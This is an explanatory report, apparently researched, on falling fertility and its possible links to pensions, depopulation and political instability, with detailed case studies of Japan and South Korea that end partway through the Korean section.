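# Falling birth rates, social instability and long-term forecasts in an age of rapid technological change

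## Birth rates below replacement: the terms, the numbers and the claimed routes to instability

Birth rates have fallen in almost every country since the middle of the twentieth century. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the world average fell from about five children per woman in 1950 to a little above two today, and that two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to sustain the population without immigration. The fall is part of a longer change called the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) shows that world population growth peaked at above 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and has since dropped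 below 1 per cent.

Fertility rates have mostly fallen below about two children per woman, the level at which forecasters long assumed the transition would end in balance. In most countries where the rate had already reached 2.1 or less by 2010, it then fell further. By 2023 it had dropped from 1.69 to 1.00 in China, from 1.84 to 1.17 in Chile and from 1.86 to 1.28 in Finland. The decline has also been faster in countries where it began later. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner estimate that the decline in births lasted more than 150 years in the earliest countries to complete it, and about 35 years in those that started between 1960 and 1990.

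Some people fear that low birth rates will lead to unaffordable pensions, stagnant economies, the fall of governments and even war. Some specialists, however, expect little harm, or a benefit. *Experts* (Nater, 2026), written for the campaign group Population Connection, cites the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and the economist Adair Turner, who think the alarm is unwarranted.

### What a birth rate measures

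Newspapers usually quote the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she had them at the rates recorded for each age in a single calendar year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's births per woman at 15, at 16 and so on up to the late forties. The sum doesn't describe the lives of real women, because the 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds in it belong to different generations, and the younger ones may behave quite differently by the time they are 40. Cohort fertility is the average number of children that women born in a given year have actually had by the end of their childbearing years. It takes decades to measure, so nobody will know the cohort fertility of women born in 2000 until the 2040s.

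The two measures diverge when women start having children later. Suppose that every woman has two children, and that the women born in each year have them about five weeks later in life than the women born a year earlier. The children of ten successive birth years then arrive over eleven calendar years instead of ten. Births in any one year drop to ten-elevenths of their previous number, and the total fertility rate falls to 1.8, even though every woman still has two children. The rate returns to 2 when the postponement stops. Demographers call this distortion a tempo effect.

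Tempo explains some of today's low birth rate in the United States. Root, Clark and colleagues, in *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?*, a briefing by eight academics, write that the American rate has run below completed family size since 2010 because first births come later. They report that most demographers expect today's young women to end up with slightly fewer children than past generations, though not as few as the yearly rate suggests. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) is more pessimistic. It compares women born in successive five-year periods at the same ages and finds each group further behind the last. The gaps are so large, it argues, that catching up is hard to imagine, since conceiving gets harder with age. Both expect American cohort fertility to fall, but they disagree about how far.

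Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and because some girls die before they can have children. With 105 boys born for every 100 girls, a woman needs 2.05 children on average to have one daughter. If 2 per cent of girls die before childbearing age, the requirement rises to 2.05 ÷ 0.98, or 2.09, which rounds to the 2.1 usually cited for rich countries. If 7 per cent die, it is 2.20. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner put the figure for the world as a whole near 2.2.

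When a birth rate stays below replacement, the population loss compounds with each generation. Geruso and Spears, quoted in the economics blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), put the average rate for the 115 richest countries at 1.5. At that rate, each generation is about three-quarters the size of its parents' generation, and the grandchildren's generation is 44 per cent smaller than the grandparents'. Any steady rate below two has the same effect, though the speed varies. *Long-term population projections* (2024) uses scenarios that run past 2100 to show that where the decline would stop depends on when, if ever, fertility climbs back.

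Depopulation, a sustained fall in the number of people, can lag decades behind low fertility because of population momentum, the growth or shrinkage already built into a population's age structure regardless of future fertility. A country with many young adults and few old people will have more births than deaths for some time even if each couple has only one child. Root and colleagues report that births in the United States have exceeded deaths in every year on record, and they do not expect this to change until 2034.

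Momentum also works in reverse. After decades of few births there are few potential mothers, so even a sudden return to replacement fertility would not stop the population from shrinking for a long while. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner roughly estimate how much decline current births imply. If people live to 85 and the number of births stays constant, the population eventually settles at 85 times the annual births. For China that means a population 47 per cent smaller than today's, and for Italy 45 per cent. They call the calculation a diagnostic rather than a forecast, since migration, longer lives or a change in births would alter the result.

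### Two forecasts for the world

The standard forecast is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Its central projection has the world growing from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. Population momentum, the growth that results from today's youthful age structure, accounts for 79 per cent of the increase to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. In 63 countries and areas, home to 28 per cent of humanity, the population had peaked before 2024. The Division puts the chance of a global peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier.

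Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) describes how successive editions of the UN's projections have lowered the expected path of world population. The UN usually revises its figures every two years, so a new edition would be due in 2026, but in late October of that year the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship. Press reports in 2026, such as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) in July, therefore still gave the figure of 10.3 billion.

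In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University circulated a much lower forecast in a paper, *Terra Incognita*. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They also think humanity probably fell below replacement in 2026, which as far as they know had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. According to the news summary *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they put the world fertility rate for 2026 at 2.19 at most, compared with 2.23 in the UN's central path and a replacement level of about 2.2.

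| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 edition | still growing at 10.9 billion in 2100 | after 2100 |
| UN, 2022 edition | about 10.4 billion | 2086 |
| UN, 2024 edition, central | just under 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| UN, 2024 edition, low scenario | 8.95 billion | 2053 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion | about 2056 |

They base their correction to the present rate on new birth counts. Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines all reported fewer births than the UN had projected, and they suspect that some African figures are too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries with recent data recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

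The date of the crossing is uncertain. Fernández-Villaverde had already placed it in 2023, in Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024). Other bodies disagree with him and with each other. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists a world rate of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau, and stresses how incomplete the world's birth registers are. *Terra Incognita* itself warns against fixing on 2026, because the estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child and the statistics may be off by more than that.

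The gap of 1.3 billion people comes from different assumptions about future fertility, not from the difference of 0.04 children. The UN expects the fall in fertility to slow. According to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*, the world rate dropped 12 per cent in the ten years to 2023, to 2.25, yet the UN projects that it will still be 2.2 in 2030. The UN also expects rates to recover somewhat in countries where they are very low. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* reports Fernández-Villaverde's objection that this rebound "does not make a lot of sense", with South Korea's projected recovery as an example. If the current trend continues instead, the result is close to the UN's low scenario, which sets fertility roughly half a child per woman below the central path. That difference lowers the projected population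 peak by more than a billion people and brings it forward by about thirty years.

The UN has revised this assumption before. According to the Population Reference Bureau, it once assumed that fertility in every country would return to replacement level in the long run, partly to avoid deciding which countries would shrink, but changed this in its 1998 series after a recovery in Europe looked unlikely. The latest birth counts favour the lower forecast. But a ten-year trend may not last thirty years, and the US Census Bureau, using much the same evidence, still projects 10.9 billion people for 2100.

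There is far less to dispute about ageing, because everyone who will be 65 in 2060 is already an adult. The US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over now outnumber children aged five and under for the first time in recorded history.

### Why low fertility has lasted

Geruso and Spears have the most direct historical evidence on whether to expect a rebound. They use cohort fertility, which tempo effects do not distort. In the Human Fertility Database, an international archive of birth statistics, cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries, and no later cohort in any of them has returned to 2.1. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* also finds no large rise in the record apart from the baby boom after the Second World War. The United States had a modest rise between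 the 1980s and the 2000s, starting from about two children per woman.

In the database countries, women born around 1976 had fewer children than women born around 1956, mostly because mothers had smaller families. Childlessness, which popular accounts blame, accounts for only 37 per cent of the fall. In an earlier version of the work, Geruso and Spears add that mothers in many populations average fewer children than replacement requires. Those populations would still shrink if every woman had as many children as mothers there now average.

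Government efforts to raise births have mostly changed their timing. A bonus can persuade couples to have a planned child sooner, which raises the yearly rate at first and lowers it later, the reverse of the postponement example. Romania tried coercion by banning abortion and making modern contraception almost unobtainable. The total fertility rate jumped briefly, but cohort fertility did not change.

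This is strong evidence that recovery is hard, but weaker evidence that it will not happen. The 24 countries went through their declines in the same few decades and influenced one another, so they are not 24 independent trials. The complete cohort records also end with women born in the 1970s. Geruso and Spears claim only that persistent low fertility is likely.

Nobody knows why births fell. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split each country's fertility since 1950 into a movement common to the whole world and a national trend. The common part peaked in 1978. The national trends now pull fertility down, with 219 out of 236 pointing downwards and none levelling off. The steepest recent falls are in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Colombia's fertility rate was about 1.0 in 2025 and Thailand's 0.87. Explanations based on the costs of living in rich countries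 fit this pattern badly, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that income, housing, childcare, women's education and urbanisation all fail to account for it. In extracts reproduced by Sawyer (2026) in *New Paper*, they judge that smartphones speed up the fall more than they cause it, and that expensive housing has opposing effects because it enriches owners while squeezing renters. Changing norms remain as an explanation "more by elimination than by conviction".

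Their own conjecture is "modernity itself". A society of large organisations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and women's position outside the home has changed faster than men's inside it. They add that children come in whole numbers, so a small shift can move a cohort from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. Suppose that, of ten women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three, making 18 children. If five of the ten each have one child fewer, the total falls to 13. This is perhaps not so small a shift, since it involves half of all women, though no single family would look very different. A larger problem with the conjecture is that modernity has spread nearly everywhere, which leaves few places to test it against. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* suggests birth control, working with long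 lags, as a simpler explanation for the turn in 1978.

The two economists expect birth rates to rebound slightly as the postponement of births ends, but not to rise much further without a large change in society. They guess that the rate will be near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will stay at 1.8.

### Fewer workers behind each pension

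The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age, which statisticians define as 15 to 64 or 20 to 64. A ratio of 25 means four people of working age for each older person, and a ratio of 50 means two. The ratio rises when births fall and when people live longer, so low fertility is not necessarily the only reason a country is ageing. It only approximates the number of pensioners per worker, which is what matters to a treasury, because many people of working age have no job and some people over 65 do.

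That number matters most under a pay-as-you-go pension, which a state pays out of the contributions of people now working. Nothing is saved up, so each year's contributions must cover each year's pensions. Write *c* for the contribution rate, *w* for the average wage, *L* for the number of workers, *p* for the average pension and *R* for the number of pensioners. Money coming in is *c* × *w* × *L*, and money going out is *p* × *R*. Setting them equal and dividing by the wage bill gives

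*c* = (*p* ÷ *w*) × (*R* ÷ *L*)

The contribution rate equals the pension as a share of the wage, multiplied by the number of pensioners per worker. If pensions are half the average wage, workers must pay 12.5 per cent of their wages (0.5 × ¼) when there are four workers per pensioner, and 25 per cent when there are two.

Every reform has to change one of these terms or bring in outside money, by taxing something other than wages or by borrowing. Later retirement has a large effect because it both adds a worker and removes a pensioner. For example, if there are 100 workers and 50 pensioners, and ten of the pensioners go back to work, the required rate falls from 25 per cent to about 18 per cent.

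Economic growth makes pensions easier to fund only if pensions rise more slowly than wages. If they rise in step with wages, *p* ÷ *w* stays the same however rich the country becomes. If the government only protects their purchasing power, *p* ÷ *w* falls as the economy grows. With real wages rising 1.5 per cent a year, a pension worth half the average wage is worth a quarter of it after 47 years, and two workers can then support a pensioner at the old contribution rate of 12.5 per cent. The pensioner can buy as much as before but has fallen far behind everybody else. New technology enters the formula through *w*, so machines that raise output without raising wages do not help a pension system funded by payroll contributions, unless the state taxes the income they earn for their owners.

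### Three kinds of instability

"Instability" covers events that differ in seriousness and probably in cause. One is electoral upheaval, in which voters leave established parties for new or radical ones while the rules of politics remain in force. Another is mass protest or the breakdown of governments, when crowds block a policy or cabinets cannot stay in office. The most serious is organised violence, meaning civil war, rebellion or war between states. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, since a country's party system can collapse without any violence.

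Writers on low fertility have proposed six main routes from births to trouble.

- Public finance: a shrinking share of people must support the rest, so governments raise contributions or cut benefits and anger somebody either way. The Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds Introduction* (2026) describes that pressure in the United States, where the working-age share of the population slid from 60 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2024.
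- Emptying regions: where the young leave and few children are born, schools, clinics and shops close, and the people who stay may turn on the parties in power.
- Immigration: foreign workers fill the gaps and their arrival provokes a backlash. Pritchett (2026), in *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, expects the number of people aged 15 to 64 to fall outright in the richest countries, China and the former Soviet Union, which would increase the demand for migrants. The supply may tighten too, since American Affairs notes that India and Mexico are themselves below 2.1.
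- The political weight of the old: retired voters become a larger bloc and protect their own benefits, and the young, outvoted, protest or give up on politics.
- Slower growth: fewer and older workers produce and invent less, and people who expected to grow richer become resentful. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* describes a test of the economic half of this argument by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues.
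- Military weakness: a country short of recruits tempts its neighbours, or its leaders attack while they still can. Aris takes global population decline as a reason to expect more wars.

The last route conflicts with an older idea that violence comes from a youth bulge, which is an unusually large share of young people among adults. If the older idea is right, low fertility should eventually make countries more peaceful.

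All six routes are slow. Fewer births in 2026 mean fewer schoolchildren in the early 2030s, fewer workers in the 2040s and fewer pensioners in the 2090s. This year's birth rate therefore cannot explain why a government falls today over the cost of pensions. The people retiring now belong to the large generations born after the Second World War, they are living longer than their parents did, and the workers paying for their pensions come from the smaller generations that followed. Falling births and political instability might also have a common cause, such as insecure work, unaffordable homes or bitterness between men and women, in which case they could occur together without either causing the other.

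Anyone who blames low fertility for a particular upheaval therefore needs to establish which of the three kinds of instability occurred, if any, by which route low fertility caused it, and whether the dates fit. They also need to consider other possible causes, such as a recession, a war, a badly designed reform or an electoral system that magnifies small swings. Finally, they need to ask whether machines replaced the missing workers, and whether the income those machines produced reached the people who were expected to pay for the old.

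## Japan: fifty years below replacement

Japan's total fertility rate fell below replacement in 1974 and has stayed there, and its population is now the oldest of any large country. Predictions of demographic trouble have therefore had longer to come true in Japan than almost anywhere else. For the first fifteen years, hardly anyone worried about low fertility. Matsuura (2026), in *Looking Back on 30 Years of Measures to Address the Declining Birthrate*, attributes this partly to population momentum, which kept the population growing, and partly to memories of leaders who had used overpopulation to justify conquest before 1945 and had pressed families to have more children during the war. In a 1990 government survey, 47 per cent of respondents still said the population was too large.

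The mood changed in June of that year, when the government published the fertility rate for 1989. At 1.57, it was just below the 1.58 of 1966, an unusual year when couples had avoided having babies because of an astrological superstition. The news became known as the "1.57 shock". Governments responded with a right to childcare leave, then more nursery places, then child allowances, and from 2019 free preschool for children aged three to five. Jiji Press' *Japan’s Births Decline to Record Low for 10th Straight Year* (2026) puts current spending to counter the decline at 3.6 trillion yen a year.

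Births kept falling. The working-age population peaked at 87 million in 1995, according to News On Japan's *Japan Depopulation Accelerates*. The total population peaked at about 128 million around 2008, 34 years after fertility fell below replacement. The fertility rate fell to 1.26 in 2005, recovered slightly, and has fallen again since 2015. Health ministry figures in Nippon.com's *Baby Decline* show 671,236 births and a fertility rate of 1.14 in 2025, both record lows, and 1.59 million deaths.

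Japan's official forecast of births was about 10 per cent too high after only two years. In 2023 the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projected 749,000 births for 2025 and did not expect the number to fall to 670,000 until 2041, as Semafor's *Japan's birthrate falls to historic lows* (2025) reports. Births fell to 670,000 some 15 years early.

Family policy may have failed partly because most of it, such as nursery places, helped only couples who had already married. Few Japanese children are born outside marriage, and a public health specialist quoted in HGPI's *Asu e no Kangae (Reflections for Tomorrow)* (2026) considers the growing number of people who never marry the largest single cause of the decline.

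### A small rise in a fire horse year

Births to Japanese nationals rose by 0.4 per cent to 320,458 in the first half of 2026, the first increase for those months in 11 years, according to Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026). The timing was surprising because 2026 is a year of the fire horse, and an old superstition holds that women born in such years are hot-tempered and bring misfortune to their husbands. Fire horse years come every 60 years in the zodiac cycle, and the last was 1966.

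In *The Year of the Fire Horse*, the sociologist Kikkawa Tōru (2025) reconstructs what happened in the last fire horse year, 1966. Births came to 1.36 million, about 414,000 below trend. But 1965 and 1967 together had 210,000 more births than expected, so couples had moved about half of the missing births to a neighbouring year. First children made up an unusually large share of the babies born in 1966, which suggests that the couples who waited were mostly already parents. Midwives had spent a decade teaching parents to space their children with contraception, and the press had covered the fire horse heavily since 1964. Kikkawa predicted no similar drop in 2026.

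That prediction has held so far. In 1966, births fell nearly a quarter below the expected number, and a shortfall that large would have meant about 74,000 fewer babies between January and June. There could still be a small effect, masked by the modest rise in births that should have followed from more couples marrying in 2024 and 2025.

The rise does not show that the trend has turned. The ministry's wider preliminary count, which includes births to foreigners, was 342,068 for the half-year, up 0.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Japan's births in H1 rise for first time in 11 years* (2026). By the end of September, the same count for the year to date was 0.3 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's 1st-Half Births Rise for 1st Time in 11 Yrs* (2026). The two figures imply that births from July to September fell by more than 2 per cent. Marriages between Japanese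 nationals also fell slightly in the first half of 2026, which makes a fall in births in 2027 more likely.

### Empty towns and a large debt

Half a century of low fertility has not brought Japan mass unrest, a breakdown of democratic government or organised violence. Elections take place on schedule and the losers leave office. The worst political crime of recent years, the murder of the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, was committed by one man with a grudge against a church.

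The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for all but a few years since 1955, lost to the Democratic Party in a landslide in 2009 and returned to power in 2012. The defeat came a year after the population peaked, but also a year after the global financial crisis. In 2007 the government had also admitted that it could not match some 50 million pension records to their owners. This scandal helped bring down the government, but it was caused by bad record-keeping rather than demographic change.

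The damage from depopulation is mostly local. Nearly 9,000 public schools closed between 2002 and 2020. Fernández-Villaverde said on the Works in Progress podcast that when a country loses 10 per cent of its people, the loss is spread unevenly. Tokyo grows, while some towns lose 40 per cent and have to close the high school, the hospital and many of the supermarkets. In 2014 a panel led by the former minister Hiroya Masuda listed 896 municipalities "at risk of extinction", meaning it expected the number of women aged 20 to 39 there to fall by at least half by 2040. A successor panel in 2024 still counted 744.

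Low fertility is only part of the reason rural Japan is losing people. Matsuura notes that rural regions generally have higher birth rates than the big cities and are shrinking because their young women leave, above all for Tokyo, where the fertility rate is 0.96. Depopulation was already a problem in 1970, when parliament passed its first law to help depopulated districts and fertility was still around replacement. Since then, low fertility has removed the surplus of young people who used to offset some of the loss. Parts of the north-east now face both problems. Miyagi, the region's most populous prefecture, has a fertility rate of only 1.00, and young women are leaving the region faster than before.

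Public debt is the other large cost. Japan's government owes more than twice the country's yearly output. Spending on pensions and health care for the old has added to the debt every year, and the stimulus programmes of the 1990s and three decades of disappointing tax revenue have also increased it. The debt has not caused a crisis, largely because Japanese savers and the central bank hold most of it and interest rates have been very low. Fernández-Villaverde warns that rates could rise as the whole world ages, and Japan would then pay much more to borrow.

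### Do old voters take the money?

Japanese commentators use the term "silver democracy" for the political influence of older people. People aged 65 and over make up about 30 per cent of the population. In the 2021 general election, turnout was about 71 per cent among people in their sixties and 37 per cent among those in their twenties. If people vote in their own interest, public spending should shift from schools to pensions and hospitals.

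Some drift in spending toward the old is unavoidable, because a country with more pensioners has more pensions to pay. Spending per person is a better test. Ohtake and Sano (2010) compared Japanese prefectures over three decades and found that a growing share of old people went with lower spending per pupil on compulsory schooling from the 1990s on, but not before. The pension evidence fits the theory less well. Tepe and Vanhuysse (2009) studied 18 rich democracies between 1980 and 2002 and found that ageing raised the total pension bill without making individual pensions more generous.

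Japan's 2004 pension reform is evidence against the view that the old rule the country. Parliament capped the contribution rate (*c* in the pay-as-you-go formula) at 18.3 per cent of wages and let the pension relative to the wage (*p* ÷ *w*) fall instead. Each year an automatic adjustment can make pensions rise more slowly than prices or wages, by an amount that depends on how fast the number of contributors is shrinking and how much longer people are living. Fernández-Villaverde credits this with stabilising the debt and correcting many of the imbalances that ageing had caused. The LDP won one seat fewer than the Democratic Party in the upper-house election a few weeks later, but the law survived.

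Older people did get some protection. The law did not allow the adjustment to cut pensions in cash terms, so it was not applied during the long years of flat or falling prices and first took effect in 2015. Today's pensioners have therefore received more than the reformers intended, and future pensioners will receive less to make up for it. This looks to me like a delay that favoured older voters, but it hardly suggests that they had captured the state.

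### Immigration and the rise of Sanseito

Immigration now divides Japanese voters more sharply than pensions do. On 1 January 2026 the country had 4,031,159 foreign residents, 354,000 more than a year earlier, while the number of Japanese nationals had fallen by 917,000, according to interior ministry data in Webindia123's *Japan's native population drops below 120 million amid record birth slump* (2026). Foreigners are still only about 3 per cent of the population, but 86 per cent of them are of working age. Governments had long discouraged immigration, but they relaxed the rules because employers could not find staff. In 2019 they created a visa for "specified skilled workers", which covers jobs including care work.

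The backlash drew voters to Sanseito, a nationalist party that had built its following on YouTube during the pandemic. It campaigned for the upper-house election of July 2025 under the slogan "Japanese First" and won 14 seats, up from one in 2022. The ruling coalition lost its majority in the chamber. The prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, resigned, and in October Sanae Takaichi, from the right of the LDP, replaced him. She appointed a minister to oversee policy on foreigners and promised stricter enforcement of the rules. In February 2026 the LDP won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, apparently with the support of many voters who wanted a harder line on foreigners.

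The electoral upheaval was fairly mild, and the party system absorbed it within a year. The early steps in the argument that low births contributed to it hold up well. The small generations born after 1974 left employers short of workers, and the shortage led governments to admit foreigners.

The last link, from foreigners to votes for Sanseito, is weaker. The price of rice had roughly doubled in the year before the 2025 election, wages had lagged behind inflation, and the LDP was still suffering from a scandal over political funds. The foreign population had been growing for years without any such reaction. Sanseito also won its seven constituency seats in populous prefectures such as Tokyo, Osaka and Aichi, rather than where the population is shrinking fastest. This is imperfect evidence, because those constituencies elect several members each, which gives small parties a better chance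 than they have in the single-member constituencies of rural Japan. Still, low fertility seems to explain much of why the foreigners came but not much of why the backlash arrived in 2025.

Takaichi has called the low birth rate Japan's "biggest problem", and a government that wants to avoid both a shrinking workforce and large-scale immigration has few remedies left, one of which is automation.

### Robots in nursing homes

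Japan has tried harder in elderly care than in any other field to make up for missing workers with robots. The health ministry expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter used at least one robot, which under the Japanese definition must sense its surroundings, make a decision and act on it. The most common kind monitors residents and alerts staff when someone has fallen or got out of bed. Others help lift people into wheelchairs, support them as they walk or wash, or keep them company.

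Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a home that cannot find staff may buy robots for that reason. The researchers instead used differences in subsidies between prefectures. From 2015 some prefectures began paying half the price of a care robot, usually up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and some planned to subsidise many more robots than others. If those plans were unrelated to how easily local homes could hire, the differences between prefectures work like a rough experiment. Economists call subsidy plans used in this way an instrumental variable. The researchers found no noticeable difference in labour market conditions between prefectures with and without subsidies, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

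By this method, robots increased the number of care workers in a home by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent. The whole increase came from staff on part-time or temporary contracts, while the change in regular employees was too small to distinguish from zero. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to call staff retention a problem. Turnover among care workers was also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

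These effects are suspiciously large for equipment subsidised at $1,000 apiece. The simple comparison shows only 3 to 8 per cent more staff. The survey also counted workers rather than hours, so part of the increase may be the same work shared among more part-timers. But Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed individual homes over time and also found more staff and better retention after robots arrived. Residents had fewer pressure sores, and staff restrained them less often. In a later summary, Lee and colleagues warn that residents fell more often in homes with robots that help them move about.

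The robots made care jobs more bearable and put no one out of work. But they did not save labour, because the homes were already nearly full and so cared for roughly the same number of residents with more staff. The additional part-timers ease the national shortage of care workers only if they would otherwise have stayed out of care work, and nobody knows whether that is true or they came from other nursing homes. The robots did not reduce the hiring of immigrants either.

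Low pay, as well as demographics, contributes to the shortage of care workers. The government fixes the prices that nursing homes may charge, and Eggleston and colleagues report that care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Higher pay would attract more workers, but taxpayers and people who pay care insurance would have to fund it.

The machines that Japanese nursing homes used in 2017 each did one job. Since then, homes have begun to use AI that monitors residents' safety, supports people with dementia and organises the work of the whole staff. Offices are trying AI too. In 2025 the government's Digital Agency gave its employees a generative-AI system called Gennai, partly because it expected the workforce to shrink. Software that takes over planning and paperwork could save labour in a way that a bed sensor doesn't. Eggleston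 and colleagues point out that the saving will be harder to measure than it was for the early robots, because so much else in the homes is changing at the same time.

### Growth per head and growth per working-age adult

Japan's reputation for stagnation rests on its total output and its output per head. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, argue that both are the wrong measure for judging an ageing economy, and propose output per working-age adult, meaning output divided by the number of people aged 15 to 64. The two measures are related by a simple identity. Write *Y* for output, *N* for the population and *L* for the number of working-age adults:

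*Y* ÷ *N* = (*Y* ÷ *L*) × (*L* ÷ *N*)

Growth in output per head is roughly growth in output per working-age adult plus growth in the working-age share of the population. Between 1991 and 2019, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.39 per cent a year, but the working-age share shrank by 0.62 per cent a year, so output per head grew by about 0.76 per cent a year. In the United States the share barely changed, so the two growth rates were almost the same.

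| Average yearly growth, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.83% | 2.58% |
| Output per head | 0.76% | 1.63% |
| Output per working-age adult | 1.39% | 1.65% |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% |
| Output per worker | 0.65% | 1.49% |

Japan almost kept up with America on the preferred measure. It grew slightly faster from 1998 on, after the worst of the collapse in Japanese share and land prices, with total growth of 31.9 per cent against America's 29.5. Many Japanese work past 65, which might inflate Japan's figures, so the economists repeated the calculation counting everyone up to age 69. Japan's growth then falls to 1.21 per cent a year and America's to 1.58, a wider gap but still a modest one.

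Japan does worse in the last row of the table, where its output per worker grew less than half as fast as in the United States. This is because a rising share of working-age adults, many of them women, took jobs while average hours per worker fell. Together, these changes raised output per working-age adult but held down output per worker. Output per hour avoids both distortions, and by that measure Japan again comes close to the United States. But part of Japan's good record came from drawing more people into work, and a country can do that only until most of those who want a job have one.

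Strong growth per working-age adult is also not enough to fund pensions. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues acknowledge that total output is what matters for servicing public debt and keeping social security solvent, and growth per head is closer to what the average person has to live on. If slow growth breeds resentment, strong growth per working-age adult is unlikely to ease it. The measure does show that low fertility had not stopped Japanese workers from becoming more productive at about the pace of other rich countries. But it did not help them catch up with America, which Fernández-Villaverde said in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024) remains much richer per worker.

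### The best case or the typical one

Fernández-Villaverde thinks it is too hopeful to expect other countries to decline as quietly as Japan. In the Works in Progress interview he calls Japan the best-case scenario in some respects, because its society is cohesive, willing to sacrifice for the future and able to agree on the pension reform of 2004. Even so, he says, Japan has "not been doing that great". He doubts that Mexico, Spain or Italy could reach a consensus like the one behind Japan's pension reform.

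One weakness of the argument is that nobody measured Japan's cohesion beforehand and predicted calm from it, so he risks inferring the cohesion from the calm it is meant to explain. The pension reform was also less peculiar to Japan than he suggests. Germany, which has a quite different political culture, added a similar demographic adjustment to its pension formula in the same year.

Japan had other advantages that are easier to verify. Its fertility fell slowly, from replacement to 1.26 over thirty years, so schools, employers and the treasury had time to adapt. The government could borrow from Japanese savers. The country was also already rich when its workforce began to shrink in the 1990s, unlike Thailand, where fertility is now lower than Japan's.

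## South Korea: the lowest national birth rate and a partial rebound

South Korea's fertility fell faster than Japan's and went much lower. The average Korean woman had six children in 1960, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026). The total fertility rate fell below replacement in 1983 and below one in 2018. It reached 0.72 in 2023, the lowest of any country. In the last quarter of that year it was 0.65, as KED Global reported, and the year's 230,000 births were half the number a decade earlier.

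Since then the fertility rate has risen, to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, with 254,300 births in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The recovery then sped up. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) gives a rate of 0.90 for the third quarter of 2026 and 218,896 births in the first nine months, 14.3 per cent more than a year earlier. South Korea may no longer have the lowest national birth rate. It had 5.0 births per 1,000 people in 2025, compared with 4.6 in Taiwan, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*.

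A population still shrinks very quickly at such rates. Take 100 people, half of them women, who have children only with each other. At a rate of 0.8, the 50 women have 40 children. About 20 of those are girls, who at the same rate have 16 children. The original 100 people therefore have 16 grandchildren. At 0.72 they would have 13, and at 0.90 they would have 20. If the rebound lasted, it would slow the decline substantially but not stop it. In August 2026 deaths still exceeded births by 6,605, according to The Korea Herald's *Births up 13% in Aug. to highest in 7 years* (2026).

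### Why births are rising

Officials and journalists mostly attribute the rebound to a large generation reaching its early thirties, couples holding weddings that the pandemic delayed, the state paying parents more, and attitudes to marriage and children becoming more favorable.

The size of the generation is the easiest factor to measure. Each birth year of the early to mid-1990s has more than 700,000 people, while those of the late 1980s have between 600,000 and 700,000, according to Asia Economy. In *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, Jihye Lee (2026), a researcher at a state institute for health and social policy, separates the effect of changes in the number of women from the effect of changes in their birth rate for each age group. Births to mothers aged 25 to 44 rose by 16,292 in 2025. The larger number of women aged 30 to 34 accounted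 for only 2,281 of these, or 14 per cent. Higher birth rates added 4,686 births in the same age group and 9,109 among women aged 35 to 39.

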